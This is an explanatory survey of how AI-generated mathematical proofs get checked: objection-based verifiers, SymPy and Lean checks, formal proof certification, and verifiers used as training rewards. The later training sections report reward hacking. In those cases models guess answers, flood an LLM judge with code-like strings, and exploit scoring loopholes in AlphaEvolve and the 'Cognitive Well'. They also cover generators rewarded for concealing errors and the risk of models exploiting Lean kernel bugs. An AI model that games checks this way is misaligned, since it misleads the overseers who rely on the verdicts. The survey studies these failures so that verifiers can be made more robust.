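The number of solutions experts must read to find a valid one grows quickly as valid solutions become rarer. At the Putnam100 rates, if only 1% of candidates are valid, experts read about 65 solutions for each valid one under voting and about 32 under OSVerify.

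The formula counts candidates, not hours. Invalid solutions pass when the verifier can't confirm an error, so those that pass may also take an expert longer than average to refute. Halving the number of candidates may therefore save less than half of the expert's time.

### Preprints, a manuscript and three conjectures

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with leading closed models, on 11 recent OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. In each one, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still hold after revision.

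This shows that OSVerify can find real mistakes in research papers that other models have already checked, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many mistakes it missed or how many of its objections the experts dismissed. The number of dismissed objections matters because, as they note, earlier model-based checkers found errors in published papers but also raised many false objections. They also didn't compare OSVerify with a single call to the same model in this test.

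All 11 preprints contained mistakes, but their main results were correct, so a verifier that rejected them for those mistakes would have discarded 11 correct results. For papers like these, the objections are more useful than the verdict, because the authors can use them to fix the mistakes.

The second case is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years. A modular curve maps onto each elliptic curve over the rational numbers, and the Manin constant compares natural differentials on the two curves. The conjecture is that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a particular curve in each family, called the optimal curve.

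In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove that c, the absolute value of the Manin constant, is 1. They lift the map through multiplication by c and show that the lift has a power series with integer coefficients. A recent theorem then implies that the lift is a modular function, so c is 1 or 2, and a separate argument rules out 2.

OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper that had been missed by human reviewers and in 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. When Nie and colleagues paired OSVerify with an AI problem-solving system, the combination also reproduced the result, whereas GPT-6 Astra Pro had needed several rounds of expert prompting. Finding the mistake is good evidence that OSVerify can catch errors that repeated ordinary reviews miss. But it is one example, and a fair comparison would also count the errors that ordinary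 reviews found and OSVerify missed.

The same combination proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, which connects symmetric functions called automorphic forms with special values of L-functions. Two concern the Plancherel algebra. The third is a commutator relation that earlier work had established only under extra assumptions and for curves of genus other than one. *Automorphic commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* (Liu, 2026) removes these restrictions.

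OSVerify gave feedback during the search and accepted the three final proofs, which experts then confirmed. Three correct acceptances are too few to reliably estimate its false acceptance rate. The solver was also never run without OSVerify, so OSVerify's contribution to the proofs is unclear.

Shurui Liu co-wrote the OSVerify, Manin constant and commutator papers and helped pose the commutator conjecture. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it means a specialist in the field was closely involved in the work, and a group without one might get less out of the same system.

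### The work left for mathematicians

Nie and colleagues present OSVerify partly as a response to the mathematician Henry Cohn, citing his warning about shifting the work of verification onto the research community. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics aims at understanding as well as answers. AI models often write solutions that are cryptic, badly motivated and full of needless calculation, which he calls "math slop". Such a solution may be correct and contain new ideas, but working through it can be slow and very unpleasant. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one.

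An objection check addresses only part of this problem. Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to read every valid solution, and Cohn's complaint applies to valid solutions too. For example, Liu polished and rewrote the commutator proof before submitting it to a journal.

The amount of material to check is also growing. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They argue that such releases will use up the limited attention of the people who have to separate good results from bad. At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per solution, the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports.

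The 11 preprints suggest that an objection check would save the most work if authors ran it before release. They could then correct the mistakes, and referees wouldn't each have to find them again.

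## What do computation and formal proof add as stages?

The validator in OSVerify is a language model, so even a confirmed objection depends on a model's judgement. Software can settle some questions without that judgement. The simplest tools test one equation at a time, while a proof assistant checks every inference in a proof. Stronger guarantees require a more exact translation of the solution, and the translation needs its own check.

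### Testing single equations

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) test equations while a model is still writing. A program scans the text for finished equations and passes them to SymPy, a computer algebra system, which substitutes sample values for the variables and compares the two sides. Solution C to √(x + 3) = x − 3 contains the false expansion (x − 3)² = x² − 9, whose two sides equal 4 and −8 at x = 1.

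Each check has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, SymPy can't evaluate it, or time runs out. An equation counts as holding if its two sides agree at the sampled values, which does not prove the equation. The program interrupts the model only when an equation fails. It then deletes everything after the faulty line, adds a sentence giving the two values that disagree, and lets the model continue, at most three times per solution. Agentic Verifier's model chooses what to test in Python, whereas this program tests every suitable equation it can extract.

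Elimelech and colleagues tried this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts per problem. A solution is "flagged" if the program found a failed equation in it.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Share of solutions flagged | Gain among flagged solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
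| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy on unflagged solutions barely changed. The models wrote 6–7% more tokens, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The overall gain for Qwen3-4B is uncertain because the error margins of its two scores overlap.

The SymPy check tests an equation without the problem's assumptions, so it can reject a claim that holds under them. If a problem states that x ≥ 0, then √(x²) = x is correct, but a test at x = −2 gives 2 and −2. The check can also wrongly reject an equation that is meant to be solved. The program skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0. By that rule it would test √(x + 3) = x − 3, which has x on both sides, and reject it at any sampled value except 6.

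The results for Qwen3-30B suggest that many alarms are unnecessary. The program flagged over half of the solutions that the model wrote without interruption, but only 37.6% of all these solutions had wrong answers. At least 15% were therefore flagged despite having right answers. Some of these alarms may have been for real slips that the model later corrected.

The program also misses many errors. It found a failed equation in 22% to 72% of the solutions with wrong answers, depending on the model. It can't detect a misread problem, a poor strategy or a mistake in prose.

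### Translating each step into Lean

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, try to prove each step instead of testing it at sample values. GPT-4o translates the step into a Lean statement. If the step rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the conclusion. Another model tries to write a proof, which Lean checks. Each step ends in one of four states:

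1. The step needs no check, for instance because it only repeats or summarises something.
2. The translation failed.
3. The translation succeeded, and Lean accepted a proof.
4. The translation succeeded, but the model found no proof.

None of these states means the step is wrong. A translation can fail because GPT-4o made a mistake, or because the step is hard to express in Lean, as in much of geometry and combinatorics. A proof may be missing because the step is false, because GPT-4o turned a valid step into a false statement, or because the statement is true but too hard for the prover. Proving the statement's negation would rule out the last explanation, but not a bad translation.

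Liu and colleagues found that a small number of attempts could prove more than 80% of the statements. Requiring a proof of every step would still reject many valid solutions, so Safe feeds the sequence of states into a small neural network that learns to turn it into a score between 0 and 1. It combines this score with that of an ordinary step-level verifier to choose among five candidate solutions, so the final choice isn't guaranteed to be correct, even though Lean guarantees the individual proofs.

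A wrong solution can also contain proved steps. Step 3 of Solution C follows from the two before it, so Lean would accept a proof of that inference even though step 2 is false. Every line of Solution B would also pass, although the solution just tries 6 and stops.

### Requiring a proof of every step

Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, do require a proof of every step. They use three small models:

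- The **Solver** writes the solution as a series of lemmas, each with explicit premises and one conclusion. The format resembles the modules of Pseudo-Formalization, but the model that solves the problem also writes the modules.
- The **Translator** puts the lemmas, and any outside facts they use, into Lean.
- The **Prover** tries to prove each one.

Scripts check the solution's format and look for information that the translation lost or replaced. A final script links the lemmas into a proof of the whole theorem. In automatic mode, any failure leads to rejection. In interactive mode, a user can correct a translation or accept a fact without proof.

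An early test used 200 solutions to easy problems, 50 of them valid. The 150 invalid ones included solutions with mistakes or poor explanations, solutions the researchers had spoiled with small false statements, bare answers, and solutions paired with the wrong problem. A single call to Qwen accepted all 50 valid solutions but also 85 of the invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 57%. The pipeline accepted 43 of the valid solutions and none of the invalid ones. If the cases were independent, its false acceptance rate on similar material is below about 2%, with 95% confidence.

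In a later test on 150 competition problems, 98.4% of the solutions that the pipeline accepted were valid, but it accepted only 60.9% of the valid solutions. The test left out most problems that are nearly impossible to formalize. The pipeline can't handle geometry or most higher mathematics.

The false acceptances that Sazonova and colleagues saw came from very easy problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of three numbers. Lean could prove these theorems without the solution, so a badly structured solution could still pass. A stronger prover would make this possible on harder problems too. A pipeline that judges written arguments therefore has to make sure its formal proof follows the solution.

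### Three kinds of error in geometry proofs

A specialised verifier can handle some of the geometry that is difficult in Lean. Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025), in *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, had models write school-level geometry proofs as sequences of theorems from a fixed dictionary. Their verifier uses Z3, a program that solves logical and algebraic constraints. It doesn't know the correct answer, and sorts errors into three tiers:

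- **Misuse of a theorem's form.** A theorem about the parallel lines GA and HD needed the line GH that joins them, but the model supplied AD.
- **Premise not established.** A model used a theorem about right triangles on BCD before showing that the angle BCD is 90°.
- **Goal not reached.** A model answered 55° for an angle, but its proof allowed any value between 0° and 180°.

Errors of form were the most common and missing premises the least common. Models easily corrected errors of form after feedback, but missing premises often persisted. The verifier reports only the first error it finds in each attempt, so these counts leave out any later ones.

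With five similar solved problems as examples and up to 15 attempts, o1 found the right number on all 50 test problems but gave a valid proof on only 40. With random examples, it found the right number on 45 and gave a valid proof on 26. Some of the failures may be due more to the unfamiliar notation than to the geometry.

The verifier's feedback was useful even without similar examples. GPT-5 proved 44% of the problems on the first attempt and 80% within five attempts. But the verifier would fail to verify some valid proofs because Z3 has no inverse trigonometric functions. For example, it can't infer from a cosine of 0.5 that an angle in a triangle is 60°.

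### What a proof assistant settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to search it for invalid steps. The proof also can't rely on an invented theorem, because every result it uses must be proved too.

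However, a Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof of the intended theorem. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives a shorter checklist. Between them, they address these faults:

| Fault | Why the file can still compile | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished placeholder | Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof | List the axioms that the theorem depends on; "sorryAx" will appear |
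| Added axiom | An author can assume a claim instead of proving it | List the axioms; only Lean's three standard ones should appear |
| Main file left out | The build can succeed without compiling the file that proves the theorem | Confirm that the build includes it |
| Theorem added without a check | Some code can bypass the kernel | Run every stored proof through the kernel again |
| Wrong statement | Lean has no record of what the author meant | Compare the theorem with a statement that experts have read |

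The Lean Language Reference recommends a program called comparator for unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted theorem matches that statement, including all the definitions behind it. It also checks the axioms and can run several independent kernels. But if the trusted file misstates the problem, comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

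### A weaker statement that compiles

Here is a Lean statement about the equation √(x + 3) = x − 3:

```
theorem narrows (x : ℝ) (h : √(x + 3) = x - 3) :
    x = 1 ∨ x = 6
```

The theorem states that if a real number x satisfies the equation, then x is 1 or 6. This is true and can be proved without placeholders or added axioms. It doesn't establish that 1 is a solution, since the theorem would still be true with "or x = 100" added at the end. Someone who saw the numbers 1 and 6 could still take it as confirmation of Solution A, which wrongly answers {1, 6}.

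The problem asks for all real solutions, so the formal statement has to work in both directions:

```
theorem solves (x : ℝ) :
    √(x + 3) = x - 3 ↔ x = 6
```

Other translations are also true but too weak. One states only that 6 satisfies the equation, which matches Solution B. Another replaces the real numbers with the integers, which matches Solution D.

Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, the square root of a negative number is 0, so the formal equation √x = 0 holds for every negative x unless the statement also requires x ≥ 0.

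Some mistranslations are easier to notice because they make the theorem false. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. The statement compiles but cannot be proved, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A failed search for a proof might lead someone to the mistake. A translation that weakens the theorem usually makes it easier to prove, so nothing fails, and only a comparison with the original problem will reveal the difference. QED's word-by-word comparison checks for such differences in prose.

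Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. According to Xena, OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the paired papers and Lean files differ in subtle or significant ways.

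### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for referees to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the proof was valid.

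The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the formal statement, which says that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes the negative even integers because they are the known "trivial" zeros. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

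This definition comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. To confirm that the proof used it, community members wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the check matched the official ones byte for byte.

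Dozens of people compiled the code. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out placeholders and added assumptions. Lean's own kernel and several separately written ones accepted the proof. The kernels checked an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why one kernel wasn't enough. During 2026, people using AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hasn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. Separately written kernels are unlikely to share a programming bug, but they could all inherit a flaw in Lean's logic. To address both risks, Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a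 proof of a false statement.

Some checks didn't finish at first. An older version of con-leche didn't support one construction in the proof and so couldn't check it, but a newer version accepted the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A verifier that counted every unfinished check as a rejection would have rejected this valid proof.

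In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) independently repeated the main checks. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines. The next day, Rubinstein reported that comparator had matched its statements and that six kernels had accepted it.

Lean confirmed within about a day that the theorem is true, but mathematicians still need a readable explanation of why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he was still drafting in late November, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove them.

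### From an informal proof to a formal one

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines a natural-language verifier with a formal check. One system, Rethlas, writes a natural-language proof and revises it until a verifying model accepts it. A separate system, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean.

They applied the combination to a question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about Noetherian local rings, a class of algebraic objects. Anderson asked whether the weaker of two conditions on these rings always implies the stronger one. After about 45 minutes, Rethlas found a counterexample using a little-known theorem that its search tool had found in the literature.

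Archon took about 80 hours to formalize the proof in roughly 19,000 lines. Much of this work involved results that the informal proof could cite without proving. Archon needed results from six earlier papers and proved them. When Mathlib lacked a definition that the original proof used, Archon sometimes found an argument that didn't need it.

The only work left to people was downloading papers that Archon couldn't access and reviewing a simplified specification of the theorem. Comparator confirmed that Archon's theorem matched this specification and that the proof used only the standard axioms. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, so writing as much code as Archon did would take one person 78 to 130 working days.

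The difference between 45 minutes and 80 hours is a good reason to run the natural-language check first.

Success in Lean doesn't show that the informal proof was complete. Rethlas had left out some small details, and Archon filled in these and larger gaps. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a grader might still deduct points from the informal proof. If Archon had failed, the theorem could still have been true and the informal proof valid.

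### Where missing libraries still matter

Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, but it doesn't cover all of modern mathematics. Ju and colleagues first tested Archon on two of the ten problems in First Proof's first round, choosing those two partly because Mathlib supported them. Archon formalized one without help and the other after a one-sentence hint. The test therefore provides little evidence of how Archon would perform in areas that Mathlib doesn't cover.

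Since then, larger systems have written the missing theory themselves. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required developing several advanced parts of number theory. Hales reports that the project produced 13 million lines in 11 days. Missing theorems no longer prevent a well-funded laboratory from using formal proof, but they make it expensive. Even checking the result can require unusual hardware. *FLT* reports that an attempt to compile the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

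Missing definitions are harder to handle, because the kernel can check the proof of a new theorem but not whether a new definition means what it should. In November 2026, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous geometry problem, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

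A wrong definition often makes a theorem false, so a proof suggests that the definitions are right. But it doesn't rule out a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive, high-quality library, not just more generated code. A team formalizing results on sphere packing found that cleaning up one company's AI-written proof took more effort than starting again. A shared library would also reduce the work of checking statements, because experts could vet a definition once and later proofs could rely on it.

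## What happens when staged verification is used to train models?

Most of the verifiers described so far check solutions without changing the model that wrote them. When a verifier is used in training, its verdicts also change the model, so the verifier's mistakes can affect all of the model's later work.

### What a reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem.

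Suppose the problem is √(x + 3) = x − 3 and the reward is 1 for the answer 6. Solution B, which tries 6 and stops, and Solution D, which considers only integers, both earn as much as a full derivation. If guessing reaches 6 more often than algebra does, the model will learn to guess.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduces this problem in a small experiment. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, and the verifier checks only the last pair. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, but a model that worked out the last pair and guessed the other ten digits, each a 1 or a 2, would earn full reward every time and be right about once in 1,024 attempts.

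Flawed solutions can also spread when developers collect them as examples for other models to imitate. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from one such collection, OpenMathReasoning, contain reasoning flaws. In their detailed results, however, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, so the flawed share is probably closer to 42%.

### Learned verifiers as targets

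A verifier that checks the whole argument can withhold the reward from Solution B. But training will reinforce any kind of flawed argument that the verifier accepts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions, using two verifiers of different quality. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

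A further check can sometimes stop the exploitation. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests software agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its output with strings resembling increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the language model judging the output, and it accepted failed attempts. Adding a separate check of the output's style solved the problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends auditing a verifier for such weaknesses before training a model against it.

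### How DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learns

DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, uses a staged verifier to train a model that writes proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score each proof in a sample as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 or 1 (complete and rigorous). A proof that cites a paper can score 1 only if it also proves the result it cites.

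The verifier learns to write an analysis of each proof and then give a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, its first reward is

R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a proof that deserves a score of 0, the verifier's reward is 1 if it assigns 0, 0.5 if it assigns 0.5, and 0 if it assigns 1.

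This reward has a loophole, because it doesn't depend on the errors the verifier reports. Solution C deserves a score of 0 because its expansion is wrong. A verifier could miss that error, falsely object that squaring an equation can lose solutions, and still earn full reward for scoring it 0.

Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a form of objection check. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give similar grades. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

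R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

Because the factors multiply, a correct score now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0.

On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. Meta-verification seems to have made the verifier's objections more trustworthy. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality measurement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues don't report a separate comparison by experts.

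### Rewarding a fair self-assessment

The trained verifier then scores proofs by another model, the generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward.

The generator writes a proof Y, followed by an analysis Z that ends with its own score, s′. The verifier's score for the proof, s, now takes the place of the experts' score. The total reward is

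R = R_format(Y, Z) · (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z).

The table gives the total reward when the layout is right and the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a generator can't solve a problem, it gets a reward of 0.24 if its output acknowledges the failure and zero if it doesn't. A correct proof gets a much higher reward, so training also encourages the generator to fix the errors it finds.

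However, the reward depends on the verifier's score for the proof, which may be wrong. Suppose the generator detects a fatal error in its proof that the verifier misses. Reporting the error earns at most 0.76, while claiming the proof is correct can earn 1. The formula therefore rewards reporting an error only if the verifier can find it.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues developed an automatic procedure for producing them:

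1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If none of the analyses finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. The procedure discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

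This labelling method combines pessimistic aggregation with an objection check, much as OSVerify did eleven months later. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

The procedure can also pass on the verifier's blind spots. If all n analyses miss an error, the flawed proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. Separate models might also miss the error, but this generator and verifier are closely related. In each round, the generator starts from the verifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that has already learned both to write proofs and to check them.

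### Contest results and newer systems

For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked proofs. It began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Experts graded the system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

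These results combine the effects of training and a very large search. Shao and colleagues didn't train a generator without meta-verification for comparison, so the results don't show how much meta-verification improved the proofs.

General-purpose models have since done better on competition problems without special training. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report a score of 87.6% on the 30 advanced proof problems in IMO-Bench, using Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $9 per problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9%, with a search that Dang and colleagues estimate could cost over $3,000 per problem. The comparison isn't exact. The $3,000 estimate assumes the maximum search, and experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, while Dang and colleagues describe expert grading only for their runs with two earlier Gemini models. By October 2026, the leading systems were also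 solving most of First Proof's much harder research problems.

### Training one model to check in both directions

Zhang and colleagues' method, AgentV-RL, trains one set of weights to act as both the forward and backward agents of Agentic Verifier.

Zhang and colleagues took problems from three public datasets, sampled eight solutions to each, and dropped the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A language model then checked the remaining solutions as either the forward or the backward agent, recording its plan, its Python calls and its verdict. The researchers kept only the records whose verdict matched the label, and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 15,000 of them.

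Reinforcement learning followed, on another 50,000 samples. The model checked each solution eight times and earned +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages that check:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct check then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each incorrect one about −1.73. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every check gets the same reward, so the method skips that solution.

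Like DeepSeekMath-V2's first reward, this one can go to a check that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. Solution C answers 4, and substituting 4 into the equation gives √7 on one side and 1 on the other. A check that rejects C for this reason earns +1, but so does one that rejects C because it mistakenly concludes that the equation has no solutions. Keeping only records with the right verdict doesn't remove bad reasons from the imitation stage either.

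The labels may be a more serious problem for the forward agent, because they appear to come from final answers. A forward agent that correctly rejects Solution B for its missing argument would receive −1, and one that ignores the gap would receive +1. Training could therefore discourage the forward agent from reporting the faults that the backward agent can't find by testing the answer.

Because the agents share one set of weights, they may also miss the same errors. The backward agent has different instructions, but if the model wrongly applies a theorem to infinite spaces, it may do so in both roles. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often both agents accept the same wrong solution. A useful test would compare that rate with the rate for two separately trained models.

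### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues measured how often correct verdicts come with inadequate reasons. They scored models on 888 proofs, first on the verdict alone, then also on whether the explanation matched the experts' analysis. Under the stricter test, the share of invalid proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections failed the stricter test. Some of the explanations that failed may have identified real errors that the experts hadn't recorded.

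Kong and colleagues then used the stricter test as a training reward. A meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120B, compared each analysis with the experts' own and gave it one of four grades. This is easier than in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the meta-verifier has no expert analysis to consult, but it requires an expert to annotate every training proof. The experts agreed with the meta-verifier 96.7% of the time.

Kong and colleagues had about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were invalid because the team had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and a verifier trained only on these might reject too many proofs. They therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 valid examples. With eight readings per proof and pessimistic aggregation, the trained verifier outperformed GPT-5.5 on a separate set of proofs. But it was trained on proofs for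 problems in the benchmark, so it may do less well on new problems.

Yang and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict can make training unstable. Their models, called ProofVerifier, write a long analysis followed by a yes or no. Even a random verdict is right about half the time, so some nonsensical analyses earn a reward. The models began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or give verdicts without reasons. Once these problems became visible, training often collapsed within five to ten updates.

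To prevent this, a second model withheld the reward from incoherent analyses. In one stretch of training, it flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of all analyses. It checked the writing but not the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented error could still earn full reward.

The length of the analyses also caused problems. Early in training, the models accepted too many proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections. Standard GRPO gives every analysis the same total weight, so each token in a short analysis has more effect on the update. This encouraged short acceptances and eventually produced almost empty analyses. Giving every token equal weight instead encouraged long, repetitive text.

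Yang and colleagues combined the two schemes, weighting the first at 60% and the second at 40%. If one analysis has 100 tokens and another has 900, the first scheme gives the short analysis 50% of the total weight, the second gives it 10%, and the combination gives it 34%.

With these changes, the accuracy of their largest model rose from 72.5% to 82.4%, and that of the smallest from 71.6% to 76.8%. The smallest model's results by error type imply that it still accepted about 43% of invalid proofs. A generator trained with this model as its source of reward would have many verification errors to exploit.

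### Marking schemes as rewards

A marking scheme gives the verifier more specific questions to answer. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used one in *QED-Nano* to train a small, 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. Despite its name, QED-Nano isn't part of the QED system.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, listing points for intermediate results, deductions for particular gaps, and claims that earn no points. One scheme gives four of its seven points for proving that a sequence is bounded. During training, GPT-OSS-20B graded each proof out of seven points. In preliminary tests, it did almost as well as the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and it grades faster, which matters because every training update requires many grades.

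Before this stage, the model had learned to imitate 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2. Qu and colleagues kept incorrect proofs in the set because they thought even these could teach the model how to write a proof. The marking schemes then had to discourage any bad arguments the model had picked up.

QED-Nano scored 40% on the proof problems in IMO-Bench. With up to two million tokens per problem to revise its work, it scored 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. This suggests that training with points for partial progress can produce a capable small model, although the imitation stage and the revision method also contributed.

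Marking schemes are harder to use for open problems, because writing a scheme requires some idea of what a correct proof contains. They also reward incomplete proofs by design. Dang and colleagues warn that without a reference solution, a grader can't reliably tell how much of a problem remains unsolved, so it may give partial marks to work that makes no real progress.

### The Cognitive Well

A search can exploit a verifier even when nobody trains the model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. A critique agent looked for loopholes in the scoring rules before each search, but the system still often found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. One user said that when the search seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

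Dang and colleagues describe a similar problem in proof writing, which they call the Cognitive Well. A solver revises a proof until the grader has no objections left. If the proof is still wrong, the remaining errors are ones the grader doesn't detect. Every later draft can then contain the same basic mistake and still get a high score.

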